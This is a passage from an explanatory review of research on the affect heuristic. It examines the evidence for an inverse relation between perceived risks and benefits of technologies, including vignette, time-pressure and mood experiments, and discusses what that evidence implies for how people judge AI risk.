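# The affect heuristic and inverse judgments of AI's benefits and risks

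## What is the affect heuristic, and what does it say about risk and benefit?

The affect heuristic is a mental shortcut in which a person judges both how dangerous and how useful something is from an overall feeling about it, instead of assessing the two separately. Affect here means a feeling, conscious or not, that something is good or bad. It is much milder than an emotion like fear. *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making* (Slovic, Peters and colleagues, 2005) calls it a "faint whisper of emotion" and gives the example of how quickly a reader senses something at the word "treasure" or the word "hate".

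The psychologists Paul Slovic and Melissa Finucane developed the affect heuristic with colleagues at Decision Research, an institute in Oregon, to explain an odd pattern in surveys called the inverse relation. The more beneficial people say a technology is, the less risky they tend to say it is. This pattern could matter for AI, since someone who comes to like AI tools might start to see AI as less dangerous without having learned anything about its dangers.

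### Why the ratings are puzzling

Risk and benefit are different things. The benefit of roller blades is an entertaining afternoon, and the risk is a collision with a car. The fun of skating doesn't make a collision less likely, so there is no obvious reason for one to fall as the other rises.

If anything, risk and benefit should rise together. Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000), in *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, argue that activities with great benefits may be dangerous or safe, but that those with small benefits are unlikely to be very dangerous, because societies forbid the ones that are. A simple example shows how this produces a positive correlation (correlations run from −1, where one quantity always falls as the other rises, to +1, where they always rise together). Among four activities, one for each combination of high or low risk with high or low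 benefit, the correlation between risk and benefit is zero. If the activity with high risk and low benefit is removed, the correlation among the other three is +0.5.

Finucane and colleagues base the positive relation on an argument about selection and present it as a hypothesis, without measurements. The relation also has exceptions. Cigarettes are dangerous and do little good but are still on sale, and vaccines do a great deal of good at very low risk. A questionnaire filled with items like these would produce an inverse relation even if participants were perfectly informed. A negative correlation across a list of technologies is therefore weak evidence on its own that people are judging wrongly.

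Still, researchers kept finding a negative correlation between perceived risk and perceived benefit, which are people's own judgments rather than measured values. *How safe is safe enough?* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) was an early and very influential report of this correlation. Its participants were members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, which the researchers described as generally liberal and environmentally minded. Some participants rated the risks of 30 activities and technologies and others rated the benefits, in a questionnaire that took at least an hour and a half. When the researchers averaged each item's risk ratings and benefit ratings separately, the items with higher perceived benefit tended to have lower perceived risk.

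### Two correlations that can disagree

In the core part of the 1978 study, no one rated both risk and benefit. Their ratings can therefore show only an across-item correlation, which is whether the technologies people rate as riskier are also the ones they rate as less beneficial. Testing for an across-person correlation, which is whether people who see more benefit in a given technology see less risk in it, would require both ratings from each person.

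These can come apart completely. Here are invented ratings from three people, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| | Vaccines | Cars | Cigarettes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | benefit 5, risk 1 | benefit 3, risk 3 | benefit 1, risk 5 |
| Ben | benefit 6, risk 2 | benefit 4, risk 4 | benefit 2, risk 6 |
| Chloe | benefit 7, risk 3 | benefit 5, risk 5 | benefit 3, risk 7 |
| Average | benefit 6, risk 2 | benefit 4, risk 4 | benefit 2, risk 6 |

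Along the bottom row, benefit falls as risk rises, and the across-item correlation is −1. Now read down any column. Chloe sees more benefit in vaccines than Ana does, and she also sees more risk in them; the across-person correlation is +1 for every item. (Chloe simply uses higher numbers than Ana. Habits like that are common in surveys, and they push across-person correlations upwards, so they cannot be what makes one negative.)

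The opposite can also happen. Suppose half a town loves both nuclear power and pesticides, and the other half hates both. The two technologies might have identical average ratings, leaving no variation across items to correlate, but across people the correlation between perceived risk and benefit would be strongly negative for each technology.

Finucane and colleagues found such a gap when they had 26 Australian psychology students rate the risks and benefits of 23 items at their own pace. Across items the correlation was −0.75, or −0.62 without cigarettes and solar power, the two most extreme items. Across people it averaged only −0.12. It was slightly positive for air travel and reliably negative for just two items, cars and cellular phones. A second group, answering against a clock, produced stronger negative correlations. With so few students each figure is noisy, but the contrast is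 large. The across-item correlation alone would have suggested a powerful tendency, yet there was little sign that the students who thought an item more beneficial also thought it safer.

The across-person correlation matters more for the affect heuristic. If feeling drives both ratings, then people who like cellular phones should rate them higher on benefit and lower on risk than people who don't. The across-person correlation is also the only one of the two that makes sense for a single technology such as AI. Neither correlation tracks one person over time, so neither can show directly that a person's perceived risk falls as their enthusiasm grows.

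### Does the 1978 finding hold up?

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study online and got mixed results on the inverse relation. Jason Frank and Gilad Feldman then planned a larger replication as a registered report, a format in which reviewers approve a study's plan before anyone collects the data. In their response to the reviewers, *Reply to decision letter #176* (Peer Community in Registered Reports), they attributed the mixed results largely to the small number of items. A correlation across items has only one data point per item, however many people fill in the questionnaire. One reviewer, Toby Wise, calculated that with 14 items, the true correlation would have to be about 0.68 for a study to have a 95% chance of detecting it.

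As in 1978, one group rated only risks and another only benefits. Frank and Feldman added a third group that rated both, which made across-person correlations possible. They planned to recruit about 1,000 Americans through the online marketplace Amazon Mechanical Turk and have them rate 18 items, 14 from the original list and four about the Covid-19 pandemic. They acknowledged that dropping 16 of the original items and shortening the session made this a loose replication.

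Frank (2022), in *Revisiting and updating the risk-benefit link*, a thesis at the University of Hong Kong, reported the results. Across items the correlation was −0.63 when separate groups did the rating and −0.69 when the same people did both. The uncertainty is wide, as one would expect from 18 data points: the 95% confidence interval for the first figure runs from −0.85 to −0.22. The across-person correlations are far more precise, since 349 people contributed to them:

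| Item | Across-person correlation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Covid-19 vaccines | −0.62 | −0.68 to −0.55 |
| Vaccinations in general | −0.53 | −0.60 to −0.45 |
| Lockdowns | −0.48 | −0.56 to −0.39 |
| Handguns | −0.46 | −0.54 to −0.37 |

Most of the other items showed a negative correlation too. These figures are much stronger than the −0.12 from the unhurried Australian students. A likely reason, though Frank did not test it, is that Americans in 2022 disagreed fiercely about vaccines, lockdowns and handguns, whereas few students have strong views for or against air travel. When everyone feels much the same about something, differences in feeling cannot produce differences in ratings. If that is right, the strength of the inverse relation for one technology cannot be assumed to hold for another, and it should be greater for technologies that divide opinion.

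### From liking to a model

Ali Alhakami and Slovic brought feeling into this research with a 1994 paper, *A Psychological Study of the Inverse Relationship Between Perceived Risk and Perceived Benefit*. They had people rate the risks and benefits of activities such as using pesticides, and also rate each activity as good or bad, nice or awful, and dreaded or not dreaded. The inverse relation for an activity was associated with how strongly people felt about it. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, while people who disliked it tended to judge its risks high and its benefits low.

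That is also a correlation, and it has more than one possible explanation. Someone who has concluded, on good evidence, that pesticides are useful and fairly safe will naturally call them good, so the liking could result from the two judgments. Finucane and colleagues nevertheless propose a model in which the feeling comes first.

People have mental images of a thing, which can be words, sounds and ideas as well as pictures. For nuclear power, these might be cooling towers, Chernobyl, clean air and a cheap electricity bill. Experience has attached a good or bad feeling to each image, some strong and some faint. Slovic, Finucane and colleagues (2007), in *The affect heuristic*, call these feelings together the "affect pool". When people answer a survey question about how risky nuclear power is, they sense whether the pool is pleasant or unpleasant overall, rather than going through accident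 statistics. If it is pleasant, they rate the risk as low. When the next question is about benefit, they consult the same pool and rate the benefit as high.

The affect heuristic is a heuristic because it saves effort. People already have an overall impression, and using it is faster than weighing pros and cons. The better-known availability heuristic, in which people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, saves effort in a similar way.

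The affect heuristic builds mostly on the work of two earlier thinkers. The psychologist Robert Zajonc argued in 1980 that a feeling is often the first reaction to a thing, and that people who believe they weighed its pros and cons often just liked it. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), the neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients whose brain damage had spared their intelligence but blunted their feelings about future outcomes. These patients kept choosing from card decks with large payoffs and occasional catastrophic losses.

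Damasio's patients are a reminder that the model does not treat feeling as a defect. Feelings usually come from experience and often guide people well, but they can persist when the facts behind them no longer hold. In an experiment that Slovic and colleagues recount, participants learned Chinese characters with English meanings, half pleasant ("beauty") and half unpleasant ("disease"). When offered pairs of characters, they chose the ones with pleasant meanings 70% of the time. The experimenters then said that the true meanings were neutral words like "desk" and "linen". The participants learned the new meanings, but their preferences did not change.

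The model is testable because it links perceived risk and perceived benefit only through feeling. Someone who hears about a technology's benefits, and nothing about its risks, should therefore feel better about it and, as a result, judge it less risky. Finucane and colleagues tested this with short descriptions of technologies, and Efendić and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in *Risky therefore not beneficial*.

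### Ratings, probabilities and verdicts

Nearly all the numbers so far are ratings on a scale with ends like "not at all risky" and "very risky", so they have no unit. Katherine Fox-Glassman, reviewing the replication plan in the exchange that accompanies Chambers (2022), *Understanding the relationship between the perception of risks and benefits*, noted that people might judge risks by lives lost and benefits by money, or think of the risks to those exposed and the benefits to society at large. A 5 for risk and a 4 for benefit therefore does not mean that the risks are greater. Correlations between the two ratings can still be used, because they only require ratings on the same scale to be comparable with each other.

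Unlike a rating of 5 out of 7, a probability can be checked against outcomes, because it refers to a stated event that either happens or doesn't. When someone gives a 10% chance of rain tomorrow, the weather can count for or against their forecast. Over many such forecasts, one can check whether it rained about a tenth of the time.

An overall verdict on whether something is worth having or doing is meant to combine its risks and benefits, so it is rational for the verdict to improve when the benefits grow. This weighing can also affect ratings of risk alone. Finucane and colleagues conceded that people asked about risk may deliberately report a "net riskiness", the risk left after subtracting the benefit. These people's ratings of risk and benefit would be inversely related even if feelings played no part.

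An experiment with forensic psychologists and psychiatrists, described in a 2005 review by Slovic and colleagues, shows that wording can change both a risk rating and a decision when the stated probability stays the same. The clinicians read another expert's assessment of a psychiatric patient, Mr. Jones. Some read that 20 out of every 100 patients like him would commit an act of violence, and others that patients like him had a 20% chance of doing so. In the first group, 41% refused to discharge him, compared with 21% in the second. In a version with 10 in 100 and 10%, the clinicians who saw the frequency also labelled him more dangerous. Follow-up work suggested that the percentage made people imagine a single person who would probably hurt nobody, while the frequency made them imagine "some guy going crazy and killing someone".

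In debates about AI, the probability at issue is often p(doom), or the catastrophe estimate, which is the probability a person gives to AI causing human extinction or a comparable disaster. These estimates don't always refer to the same event, because people differ over which disasters count as comparable and how many years they have in mind. Neither a risk rating nor a verdict on AI can substitute for this probability. Someone may rate AI as very risky because of fraud and lost jobs, yet put the chance of extinction at one in a thousand. Someone else may put it at one in ten and still want AI built, because they expect great benefits if extinction doesn't happen.

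Slovic and colleagues propose that people can use affect as a cue when judging probabilities as well as when giving ratings. But the surveys that found the inverse relation asked for ratings, so they don't show whether, or how much, feeling more positive about AI changes a person's p(doom).

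## Does information about benefits lower perceived risk?

Information about benefits lowers perceived risk slightly on average, but many people's risk ratings don't change. The evidence comes from experiments in which people rate a technology, read only about its benefits, and then rate its risks again. Alhakami and Slovic had preliminary data of this kind in 1994, according to a European Food Safety Authority report, *Technical assistance in the field of risk communication* (2021). Finucane and colleagues ran a full experiment as the second study in their 2000 paper.

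### The Oregon experiment

Students at the University of Oregon rated how risky and how beneficial nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives were for American society, on 10-point scales. They then read a vignette of a paragraph or two about each technology and rated it again on both scales. Each student was randomly assigned one kind of vignette for all three technologies, describing either high benefits, low benefits, high risks or low risks. Students read in the instructions that there was another side to each technology, but that it was being set aside for now.

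In the high-benefit vignette about nuclear power, participants read that nuclear plants don't need dwindling fossil fuels or oil from distant countries, and that they could supply almost unlimited electricity to a growing economy. It contained nothing about accidents, radiation or waste. The low-risk vignette covered only safety. Participants read that federal regulators work at every plant and that even the accident at Three Mile Island harmed nobody's health.

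The attribute that a vignette describes is the manipulated attribute, and the other is the unmanipulated attribute. If people judge both from one overall feeling, the unmanipulated attribute should change as well:

| What the vignette describes | Feeling about the technology | Predicted change in the unmanipulated attribute |
|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Better | Perceived risk falls |
| Low benefit | Worse | Perceived risk rises |
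| High risk | Worse | Perceived benefit falls |
| Low risk | Better | Perceived benefit rises |

People who judge risk and benefit separately should give nuclear power the same risk rating after reading the high-benefit vignette as before, because the vignette contains no information about risk.

The results for the low-risk vignette about nuclear power fit the affect heuristic well. After students read it, their average rating of nuclear power's risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, as expected from a paragraph about safety. Their average rating of its benefits rose from 5.25 to 6.02, even though they had read nothing about benefits. This 0.77-point rise was almost as large as the 0.87-point fall in the risk rating.

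Finucane and colleagues give before-and-after averages only for this case. For the others they plot t-values, which measure how large an average change is relative to chance variation. The four kinds of vignette covered three technologies, making 12 cases, each with one t-value for the manipulated attribute and one for the unmanipulated one. The unmanipulated attribute moved as predicted in ten cases, including all three with high-benefit information. The two exceptions involved low-benefit information, about nuclear power and about food preservatives. Across the 12 cases, the correlation between the two t-values was −0.75.

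(Finucane and colleagues give the number of students as 213, but their four groups of 56, 56, 54 and 53 add up to 219, which is also the number they use in their analysis. The discrepancy is too small to affect the conclusions.)

### How many people changed their ratings?

Many people didn't respond as predicted, which the averages don't show. Finucane and colleagues counted each student's response to each vignette as one trial, for a total of 657. The vignette moved the rating it targeted in the intended direction in only half of these trials. In that half, the other rating moved as predicted 45% of the time, moved the opposite way 23% of the time and didn't change 31% of the time. Both ratings therefore moved as predicted in about 149 of the 657 trials, or 23%.

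King and Slovic (2014), in *The Affect Heuristic in Early Judgments of Product Innovations*, repeated the experiment with 150 students and three new products: a "Power Mat", vaccine strips and a simple GPS device. They wanted to know whether the effect would appear for things that people had no settled opinion about. Their students gave their own view of each product, instead of judging its effects on society, and spent about half an hour on unrelated tasks between the first rating and the vignette. The correlation across the 12 pairs of t-values was −0.87. The trial counts were also somewhat more favourable to the affect heuristic:

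| | Finucane and colleagues, 657 trials | King and Slovic, 450 trials |
|---|---|---|
| **Manipulated attribute** | | |
| Moved as intended | 50% | 59% |
| Moved the wrong way | 16% | 27% |
| No change | 33% | 14% |
| **Unmanipulated attribute, when the manipulated one moved as intended** | | |
| Moved as predicted | 45% | 62% |
| Moved the opposite way | 23% | 17% |
| No change | 31% | 21% |
| **Unmanipulated attribute, all trials** | | |
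| Moved as predicted | 34% | 51% |
| Moved the opposite way | 22% | 28% |
| No change | 44% | 21% |

King and Slovic's vignettes both worked and backfired more often. Subtracting the failures from the successes leaves nearly the same margin in both studies, 34 percentage points in the first and 32 in the second. The half-hour gap may be one reason for the extra movement in both directions, since students who have forgotten their first rating are less likely to repeat it.

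Both papers emphasise the middle block of the table, which probably overstates the effect. It covers only trials in which the manipulated attribute moved as intended, and that can happen by chance. Suppose a student in the high-benefit group happens to feel warmer towards natural gas the second time. She rates its benefits higher and its risks lower, and her trial counts as a success even if she ignored the vignette. King and Slovic's data contain some evidence of such drift. Even when the manipulated attribute moved the wrong way, the other attribute moved inversely to it in 52% of trials. Risk and benefit ratings seem to be linked whatever causes them to change, and that link isn't an effect of the information.

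The bottom block avoids this problem because it includes everyone. In both studies, a little over six in ten of the unmanipulated ratings that changed did so in the predicted direction, compared with about half if the information had no effect. The tendency is real, but it would not reliably predict how any one reader will respond.

The counts for high-benefit information are even weaker in the second study. King (2011), the dissertation in which the experiment first appeared, reports the results by type of vignette. High-risk information raised perceived risk in 75% of trials, but high-benefit information raised perceived benefit in only 43% and lowered it in 38%. For the Power Mat, the high-benefit vignette did not reliably change perceived benefit, and perceived risk rose, contrary to the prediction. Because high-benefit information often failed to raise perceived benefit, it is hard to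 test here whether a rise in perceived benefit lowers perceived risk. King and Slovic mention that people tend to view innovations favourably from the start, which may have left little room for good news to improve the students' opinions.

### A larger replication

Counting trials also discards information, as Efendić and colleagues pointed out when they replicated the Oregon experiment. A one-point drop in a rating counts as much as a six-point drop. The method also does not account for the likely similarity between each person's three trials.

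Two teams collected the new data separately, one from Americans on Mechanical Turk and the other from Britons on a similar site, Prolific. Each published its analysis plan in advance. Together they had 1,552 participants after exclusions, about seven times as many as the original study, and 4,656 trials. The vignettes were the same as in 2000. Efendić and colleagues excluded anyone who had guessed the hypothesis, which gives some protection against participants changing their ratings to be helpful. They found no sign that the results differed between the two samples.

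They analysed the changes with mixed-effects models. These are regressions that allow for the possibility that some people, and some technologies, produce larger changes than others, so that three ratings from one person don't count as evidence from three people. The models confirmed the inverse pattern overall. The average changes in the unmanipulated attribute were:

| What the vignette described | Unmanipulated attribute | Predicted | Average change on a 10-point scale |
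|---|---|---|---|
| High benefit | Perceived risk | Fall | −0.62 |
| Low benefit | Perceived risk | Rise | −0.14 |
| High risk | Perceived benefit | Fall | −1.01 |
| Low risk | Perceived benefit | Rise | +0.74 |

The first row gives the best available evidence on whether information about benefits lowers perceived risk. Reading about benefits lowered risk ratings by about 0.6 points, or 7% of the scale's nine-step length. Participants gave their second ratings right after reading, so nobody knows whether the change would have lasted until the next day.

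### Why a correlation of −0.8 can go with a small effect

The replication also found very strong correlations between t-values, −0.87 in the American sample and −0.84 in the British one. Because of how these correlations are constructed, they do not show that information about benefits strongly affects perceived risk.

A t-value is an average change divided by its standard error, which is roughly how much the average would vary if the researchers repeated the study with new people. The standard error shrinks as the sample grows, so if four times as many people show the same average change, the t-value doubles. A small change in a large sample can therefore produce a large t-value. The t-value measures how sure one can be that there was a change, rather than how big the change was.

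The correlation also doesn't reflect how large the effects were. If every t-value in the Oregon experiment had been a tenth as large, the correlation would still have been −0.75.

The design also makes a strong correlation likely. Two kinds of vignette raise the attribute they manipulate and two lower it, so the 12 points form two clusters, one for "high" information and one for "low". If the unmanipulated attribute tends to decrease in the "high" cluster and increase in the "low" one, even slightly, a line through both will fit quite well.

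Finally, each of the 12 dots on the graph is an average over many people, which hides the differences between them. For nuclear power, perceived benefit rose by an average of 0.77 points, with a t-value of 3.33. Dividing the first by the second gives a standard error of 0.23, which in a group of about 55 students implies a standard deviation of about 1.7 points, more than twice the average change. Some students must have raised their ratings of nuclear power's benefits a great deal, while plenty of others left them unchanged or lowered them.

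### Information about risk has the larger effect

In the replication, reading that a technology had few benefits did not raise participants' ratings of its risks, as had been predicted it would. Their risk ratings fell very slightly, even though the vignettes lowered perceived benefit considerably. Two of the three low-benefit cases in the Oregon experiment did not fit the prediction either, so the result is unlikely to be due to chance.

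Efendić and colleagues offer several explanations. One is that low-benefit information is too dull to change how people feel. For instance, the vignette about natural gas said that gas can produce heat but cannot replace electricity for lighting or refrigeration, which seems unlikely to make readers dislike gas. By contrast, the high-risk vignette about nuclear power mentioned Chernobyl and plutonium. A related explanation is that people pay more attention to risks than to benefits.

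Another explanation is that people have noticed that useless things are rarely very dangerous, so they may take a technology's lack of benefits as a reason to think it fairly safe. If the same information also made them like the technology less, that would raise its perceived risk, and the two effects could cancel out. This is plausible, but the experiment could not separate the two effects.

People might also rate risks a little lower the second time just because they have grown used to the question. Neither the Oregon experiment nor the replication can rule this out, because neither had a control group that gave both sets of ratings without reading anything relevant in between. If this drift amounted to −0.38 points, then high-benefit information lowered perceived risk by 0.24 points and low-benefit information raised it by the same amount. There is no direct evidence of such a drift, but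 because it is possible, neither the −0.62 nor the −0.14, taken alone, is a secure estimate of the information's effect.

Comparing the groups with each other avoids this problem, because any drift should affect them all. Perceived risk fell by 0.62 points in the high-benefit group and by 0.14 in the low-benefit group, a difference of 0.48. Perceived benefit fell by 1.01 points in the high-risk group and rose by 0.74 in the low-risk group, a difference of 1.75. So information about risk affected perceived benefit more than three times as much as information about benefit affected perceived risk.

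The risk vignettes were only slightly more persuasive than the benefit vignettes. In the mixed-effects model, ratings of risk differed by about 2.8 points between the high and low versions of the risk vignettes, and ratings of benefit differed by about 2.3 points between the two versions of the benefit vignettes. The benefit vignettes were therefore quite effective at changing perceived benefit, but only about a fifth of that difference carried over to perceived risk, compared with nearly two thirds carrying over from perceived risk to perceived benefit with the risk vignettes.

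### Vaccines

Experiments on vaccines have found the same link, and in one case information about benefits had the larger effect. Mostafapour, Meyer and Scholer (2019), in *Exploring the effect of risk and benefit information provision on vaccination decision-making*, found that giving people information about either a vaccine's risks or its benefits changed how they perceived both. They suggest that a campaign could therefore expect similar results from addressing either worries about safety or doubts about effectiveness.

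Felgendreff, Renkewitz and Betsch (2023) used a stricter test in *How Communicating Vaccine Benefits and Harms in Fact Boxes Affects Risk Perceptions*. Participants read a table of numbers about a vaccine for an invented disease, "dysomeria". In the first experiment, an unvaccinated person exposed to the virus had a 48% chance of infection, which vaccination reduced to 38.4%, 9.1% or zero, depending on the version of the table. The researchers varied the side effects separately. In one version 16.8% of vaccinated people got a fever, and in the other 33.6% did, with similar doubling for headaches and rashes. Participants then rated the risk of the vaccination from 0 to 100.

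Participants who read about the least effective vaccine rated vaccination as riskier than did those who read about the two more effective ones. Ratings for those two did not differ. After allowing for side effects, effectiveness accounted for about 8% of the variation in the ratings. Doubling the side effects accounted for about 1%, and this effect disappeared when the researchers included participants who had failed a comprehension test. In a second experiment, with 541 people, effectiveness accounted for about 5% and side effects for 1%. Felgendreff and colleagues call the effects small, but the vaccine's effectiveness influenced its perceived risk more than its side effects did.

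This makes it hard to argue that risk information always has more influence. The table's contents may explain the difference, since its benefits concerned a disease that could cause meningitis, while its harms were fevers, headaches and rashes. Perhaps people respond most to whichever information involves the more serious outcome, although the experiments did not vary the severity of the disease or the harms.

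Participants in the vaccine experiments also knew more about the risks than the Oregon students did. The high-benefit vignette in Oregon didn't mention nuclear accidents, so the students could guess at the risk. Felgendreff's participants saw the rates of side effects in a table, and those in the main analysis had shown that they could read it. Their risk ratings still depended on the benefits. People can therefore rate something as less risky even when the stated chances of harm stay the same.

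However, some participants may have counted the chance of catching the disease as part of the risk of relying on a vaccine that hardly works. In that sense, a more effective vaccine really is less risky, and the ratings can be explained without appealing to feelings. Felgendreff and colleagues did not measure how participants felt about the vaccine, so we can't tell from their results which explanation is right.

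## Is feeling the cause, or something else?

Feeling probably contributes to the inverse relation, but the evidence for that is much weaker than the evidence that the relation exists. The vignette experiments show that information about benefits can change ratings of risks, and vice versa, but not what connects the two. Neither the Oregon experiment nor its replication asked people how they felt about nuclear power before and after reading, so the model's claim that feeling is the link remains an assumption. Efendić and colleagues acknowledge that their replication "does not speak to the mechanism", and that many other studies have the same gap.

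The researchers ran a mediation analysis, which tests statistically whether an effect passes through an intermediate variable. They had no measure of feeling about the technology, so they used the rating that the vignette targeted as the intermediate variable. Changes in the targeted rating accounted for changes in the other one. That would happen if feeling drove both ratings, but also if people worked out the benefit from the risk by reasoning. The analysis was also exploratory, meaning that they had not included it in the plans they published in advance.

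Researchers can test whether feeling matters by making it harder for people to reason, or by changing their feelings without telling them anything about the technology.

### Rating against the clock

In the first study of their 2000 paper, Finucane and colleagues used time pressure to try to limit reasoning. The comparison group of 26 Australian students rated 23 items at their own pace. Another 28 students rated the same items with 5.2 seconds for each rating, as an on-screen clock counted down from green to red. If they ran out of time, a yellow sign flashed and the computer beeped until they answered.

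If consulting a feeling is quicker, students in a hurry should rely more on feeling, and their ratings of risk and benefit should have a stronger inverse relationship. Finucane and colleagues tested this with across-item, across-person and within-person correlations. The within-person correlation shows whether a student rates the items they consider riskier as less beneficial.

| Correlation between perceived risk and benefit | With time pressure | Without time pressure |
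|---|---|---|
| Across items, using average ratings | −0.80 | −0.75 |
| Within a person, averaged over students | −0.45 | −0.33 |
| Across people, averaged over items | −0.37 | −0.12 |

All three differences are in the predicted direction. The across-person correlation became more negative for 19 of the 23 items, and for alcohol it went from 0.07 to −0.71.

Still, this is weak evidence. The difference between the within-person correlations had a p-value of 0.05 on a one-tailed test, which only counts differences in the predicted direction. A test that counts differences in either direction gives about 0.11, which most psychologists would not call a finding. The across-person difference looks stronger, but with 26 people, a true correlation of zero will typically come out about 0.2 too high or too low, and the difference was statistically significant for only five items. The 19 items are also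 not independent evidence, since the same students rated all of them. A few people with strong likes and dislikes in the hurried group could have shifted many items at once.

The time pressure was also mild. Students with the clock took about 4.4 seconds per rating, compared with about 5.5 for students without it. It would be surprising if people could carefully weigh the pros and cons of chemical plants in 5.5 seconds but not in 4.4. The clock and the beeping may have mattered more than the lost second. Finucane and colleagues expected them to raise arousal and so make feelings more prominent, but they could equally have made students careless about what each question meant.

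### Changing the mood but not the facts

Integral affect is feeling caused by the thing being judged, such as unease about nuclear power. Incidental affect is a mood caused by something else, such as a rainy morning. Mood is useful to researchers because it contains no information about nuclear power, so if a change of mood changes people's ratings, the effect is hard to attribute to reasoning about the technology.

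The classic experiments on this question are in Schwarz and Clore (1983), *Mood, misattribution, and judgments of well-being*. In one, 61 undergraduates sat in a cramped, soundproofed room, described a happy or sad event in their lives, and then rated how satisfied they were with life in general. The experimenters told some of them that the room tended to make people tense and depressed. Sad memories made students less satisfied with their lives, but those who could blame the room for their bad mood discounted it. In the other experiment, an interviewer phoned 84 people on sunny or rainy days. People were less satisfied with their lives when it rained, unless the interviewer had first asked about the weather.

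In their retrospective *Mood as Information*, Schwarz and Clore (2003) say that noticing the source of a mood made a difference in these experiments only to people in bad moods. Psychologists often cite the experiments for the idea that noticing the source removes a mood's effect on judgment, but the results give no reason to think this is true of people in good moods.

The weather result has also held up poorly. Simonsohn (2015), in *Rain & Happiness*, cites a survey with 90,000 observations from Australia and another with a million from the United States, neither of which found that weather affected life satisfaction. The original difference was 1.7 points on a ten-point scale, which is larger than the gap of about 1.5 between people who married in the past year and people who were widowed in it. Simonsohn adds that this doesn't refute the theory that people use their moods as information,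 partly because weather has very little effect on mood. In any case, Schwarz and Clore asked about life satisfaction, not risk.

Västfjäll, Peters and Slovic (2008), in *Affect, risk perception and future optimism after the tsunami disaster*, did ask about risk. They recruited 125 people in Sweden a few months after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, in which more than 600 Swedes died or went missing. Some wrote down the first three images that the word "tsunami" brought to mind, and a control group did the same for the word "round". Everyone then rated how likely 15 events were to happen to them, including a heart attack before age 50, gum problems, an encounter with a dangerous snake on holiday and marriage to someone wealthy.

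Before giving these ratings, the people who had thought about the tsunami also listed other major natural disasters from the past century. Some had to list two, which is easy, and others six, which is hard. On an index where lower numbers mean more pessimism, the control group averaged −0.19, the group that listed two disasters −0.96, and the group that listed six −0.22. Both tsunami groups reported lower well-being than the control group, but feeling worse didn't affect the estimates of the people who listed six. Västfjäll and colleagues think that struggling to come up with six examples made these people doubt that their feelings were a good guide to risk.

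This is better evidence than the clock experiment, because a tsunami has no bearing on gum problems. It suggests that feeling can change how likely people think a bad event is, even when the feeling comes from something unrelated to the event. But nobody in the experiment rated benefits, so it can't show that feeling links judgments of risk and benefit.

For *The affect heuristic, mortality salience, and risk* (2014), Västfjäll, Peters and Slovic surveyed a representative sample of 733 Swedes in the months after the tsunami, asking how they felt and how risky and beneficial they considered various everyday matters. People who reported more negative affect perceived higher risk, and their judgments of risk and benefit had a stronger inverse relation. The survey measured feelings the respondents already had, although Efendić and colleagues cite it as a study that manipulated mood. Anxious people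 may both feel worse and see more danger, without one causing the other.

The replication appeared to find the opposite. Its 776 American participants used sliders to rate how pleasant and how energised they felt at the time. The inverse link between the changes in the two ratings of AI was stronger among people who felt more pleasant. Efendić and colleagues suggest that people in a good mood rely more on mental shortcuts. The result is fragile because the p-value was 0.025 and the analysis also tested whether feeling energised, alone or in combination with feeling pleasant, changed the link, which made a chance finding more likely. Few participants were in a bad mood, so the study could not properly test the Swedish survey's finding.

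The two results would be consistent if any strong mood makes people rely on feeling, but the theory would then fit almost any outcome, which would make it harder to test. Mood also doesn't always affect ratings in the same direction. *The Arithmetic of Emotion* (2016) reviews studies in which a mood pushed judgments the opposite way. For example, people who had spent time in a pleasant room rated their lives more highly but were less satisfied with their own housing, presumably because it compared badly with the room.

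The most informative experiment would put some people in a good mood and others in a bad one, then have everyone rate the risks and benefits of the same technologies. If feeling links the two ratings, the happier group should see less risk and more benefit. None of the studies above did this. The 2008 experiment had no benefit ratings, and the 2014 survey and the replication did not control anyone's mood.

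### People who distrust their first answer

Some people are better than others at resisting the first answer that comes to mind. A standard test of this includes this problem: a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, so how much does the ball cost? Most people think of ten cents, but the answer is five. If the inverse relation comes from a quick feeling, it should be weaker in people who do well on such questions.

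Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, found some support for this among 41 students at Linköping University in Sweden. The students rated the risks and benefits of 64 activities, and the correlation between each student's risk and benefit ratings served as the measure of reliance on the affect heuristic. Students who scored better on the reflection test tended to have weaker inverse relations (the correlation between the score and the measure was 0.44). The correlation was 0.32 (p = 0.043) after controlling for general intelligence. This is weak evidence because the sample was small and the study tested eight different abilities, and the researchers themselves advise caution.

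A strong inverse relation on this measure is also weak evidence that a person is judging by feeling, because someone with no feelings about the activities could give much the same ratings just by knowing the facts. The activities ranged from taking ecstasy (average risk 6.28 out of 7, average benefit 1.65) to reading (risk 1.42, benefit 6.10), and included smoking, cocaine, shoplifting, drinking water and eating a salad.

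Reflective students showed a weaker inverse relationship between their risk and benefit judgments. They may have overridden their feelings, as Skagerlund and colleagues propose, or they may have read the questions more carefully and taken more trouble to distinguish "risky" from "bad for you". The correlation is consistent with both explanations.

### Do people report a net verdict?

Feeling may not be the cause. Finucane and colleagues conceded that people asked about risks may report "net riskiness", which is the risks minus the benefits. If people asked about benefits also subtract the risks, both answers express one overall judgment, which they could reach by careful thought rather than feeling.

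Another study by Skagerlund and colleagues rules out the possibility that people adjust their second answer to fit their first. In it, 575 Swedish adults rated the 64 activities, some for risk only, some for benefit only and some for both. Across activities, the correlation between risk and benefit was −0.86 when different people gave the two ratings and −0.85 when the same people gave both. But the study doesn't rule out the net-verdict explanation, because someone asked only about risk can still subtract the benefits.

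Two other results count against the idea that people subtract benefits from risks when they rate risk. Subtraction takes effort, so time pressure should weaken the inverse relation, but in the Australian experiment the relation seemed to get stronger. The replication's low-benefit vignettes are stronger evidence. People who were subtracting should have reported more risk after reading them, but participants reported slightly less. If the vignettes were dull, they may not have changed anyone's feelings, but dullness wouldn't affect subtraction. Drift between the two ratings could have hidden a small increase in reported risk, so this result isn't conclusive. Some people probably do report risk net of benefit, but this seems unlikely to be the main explanation for the inverse relation.

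### Feeling or attitude?

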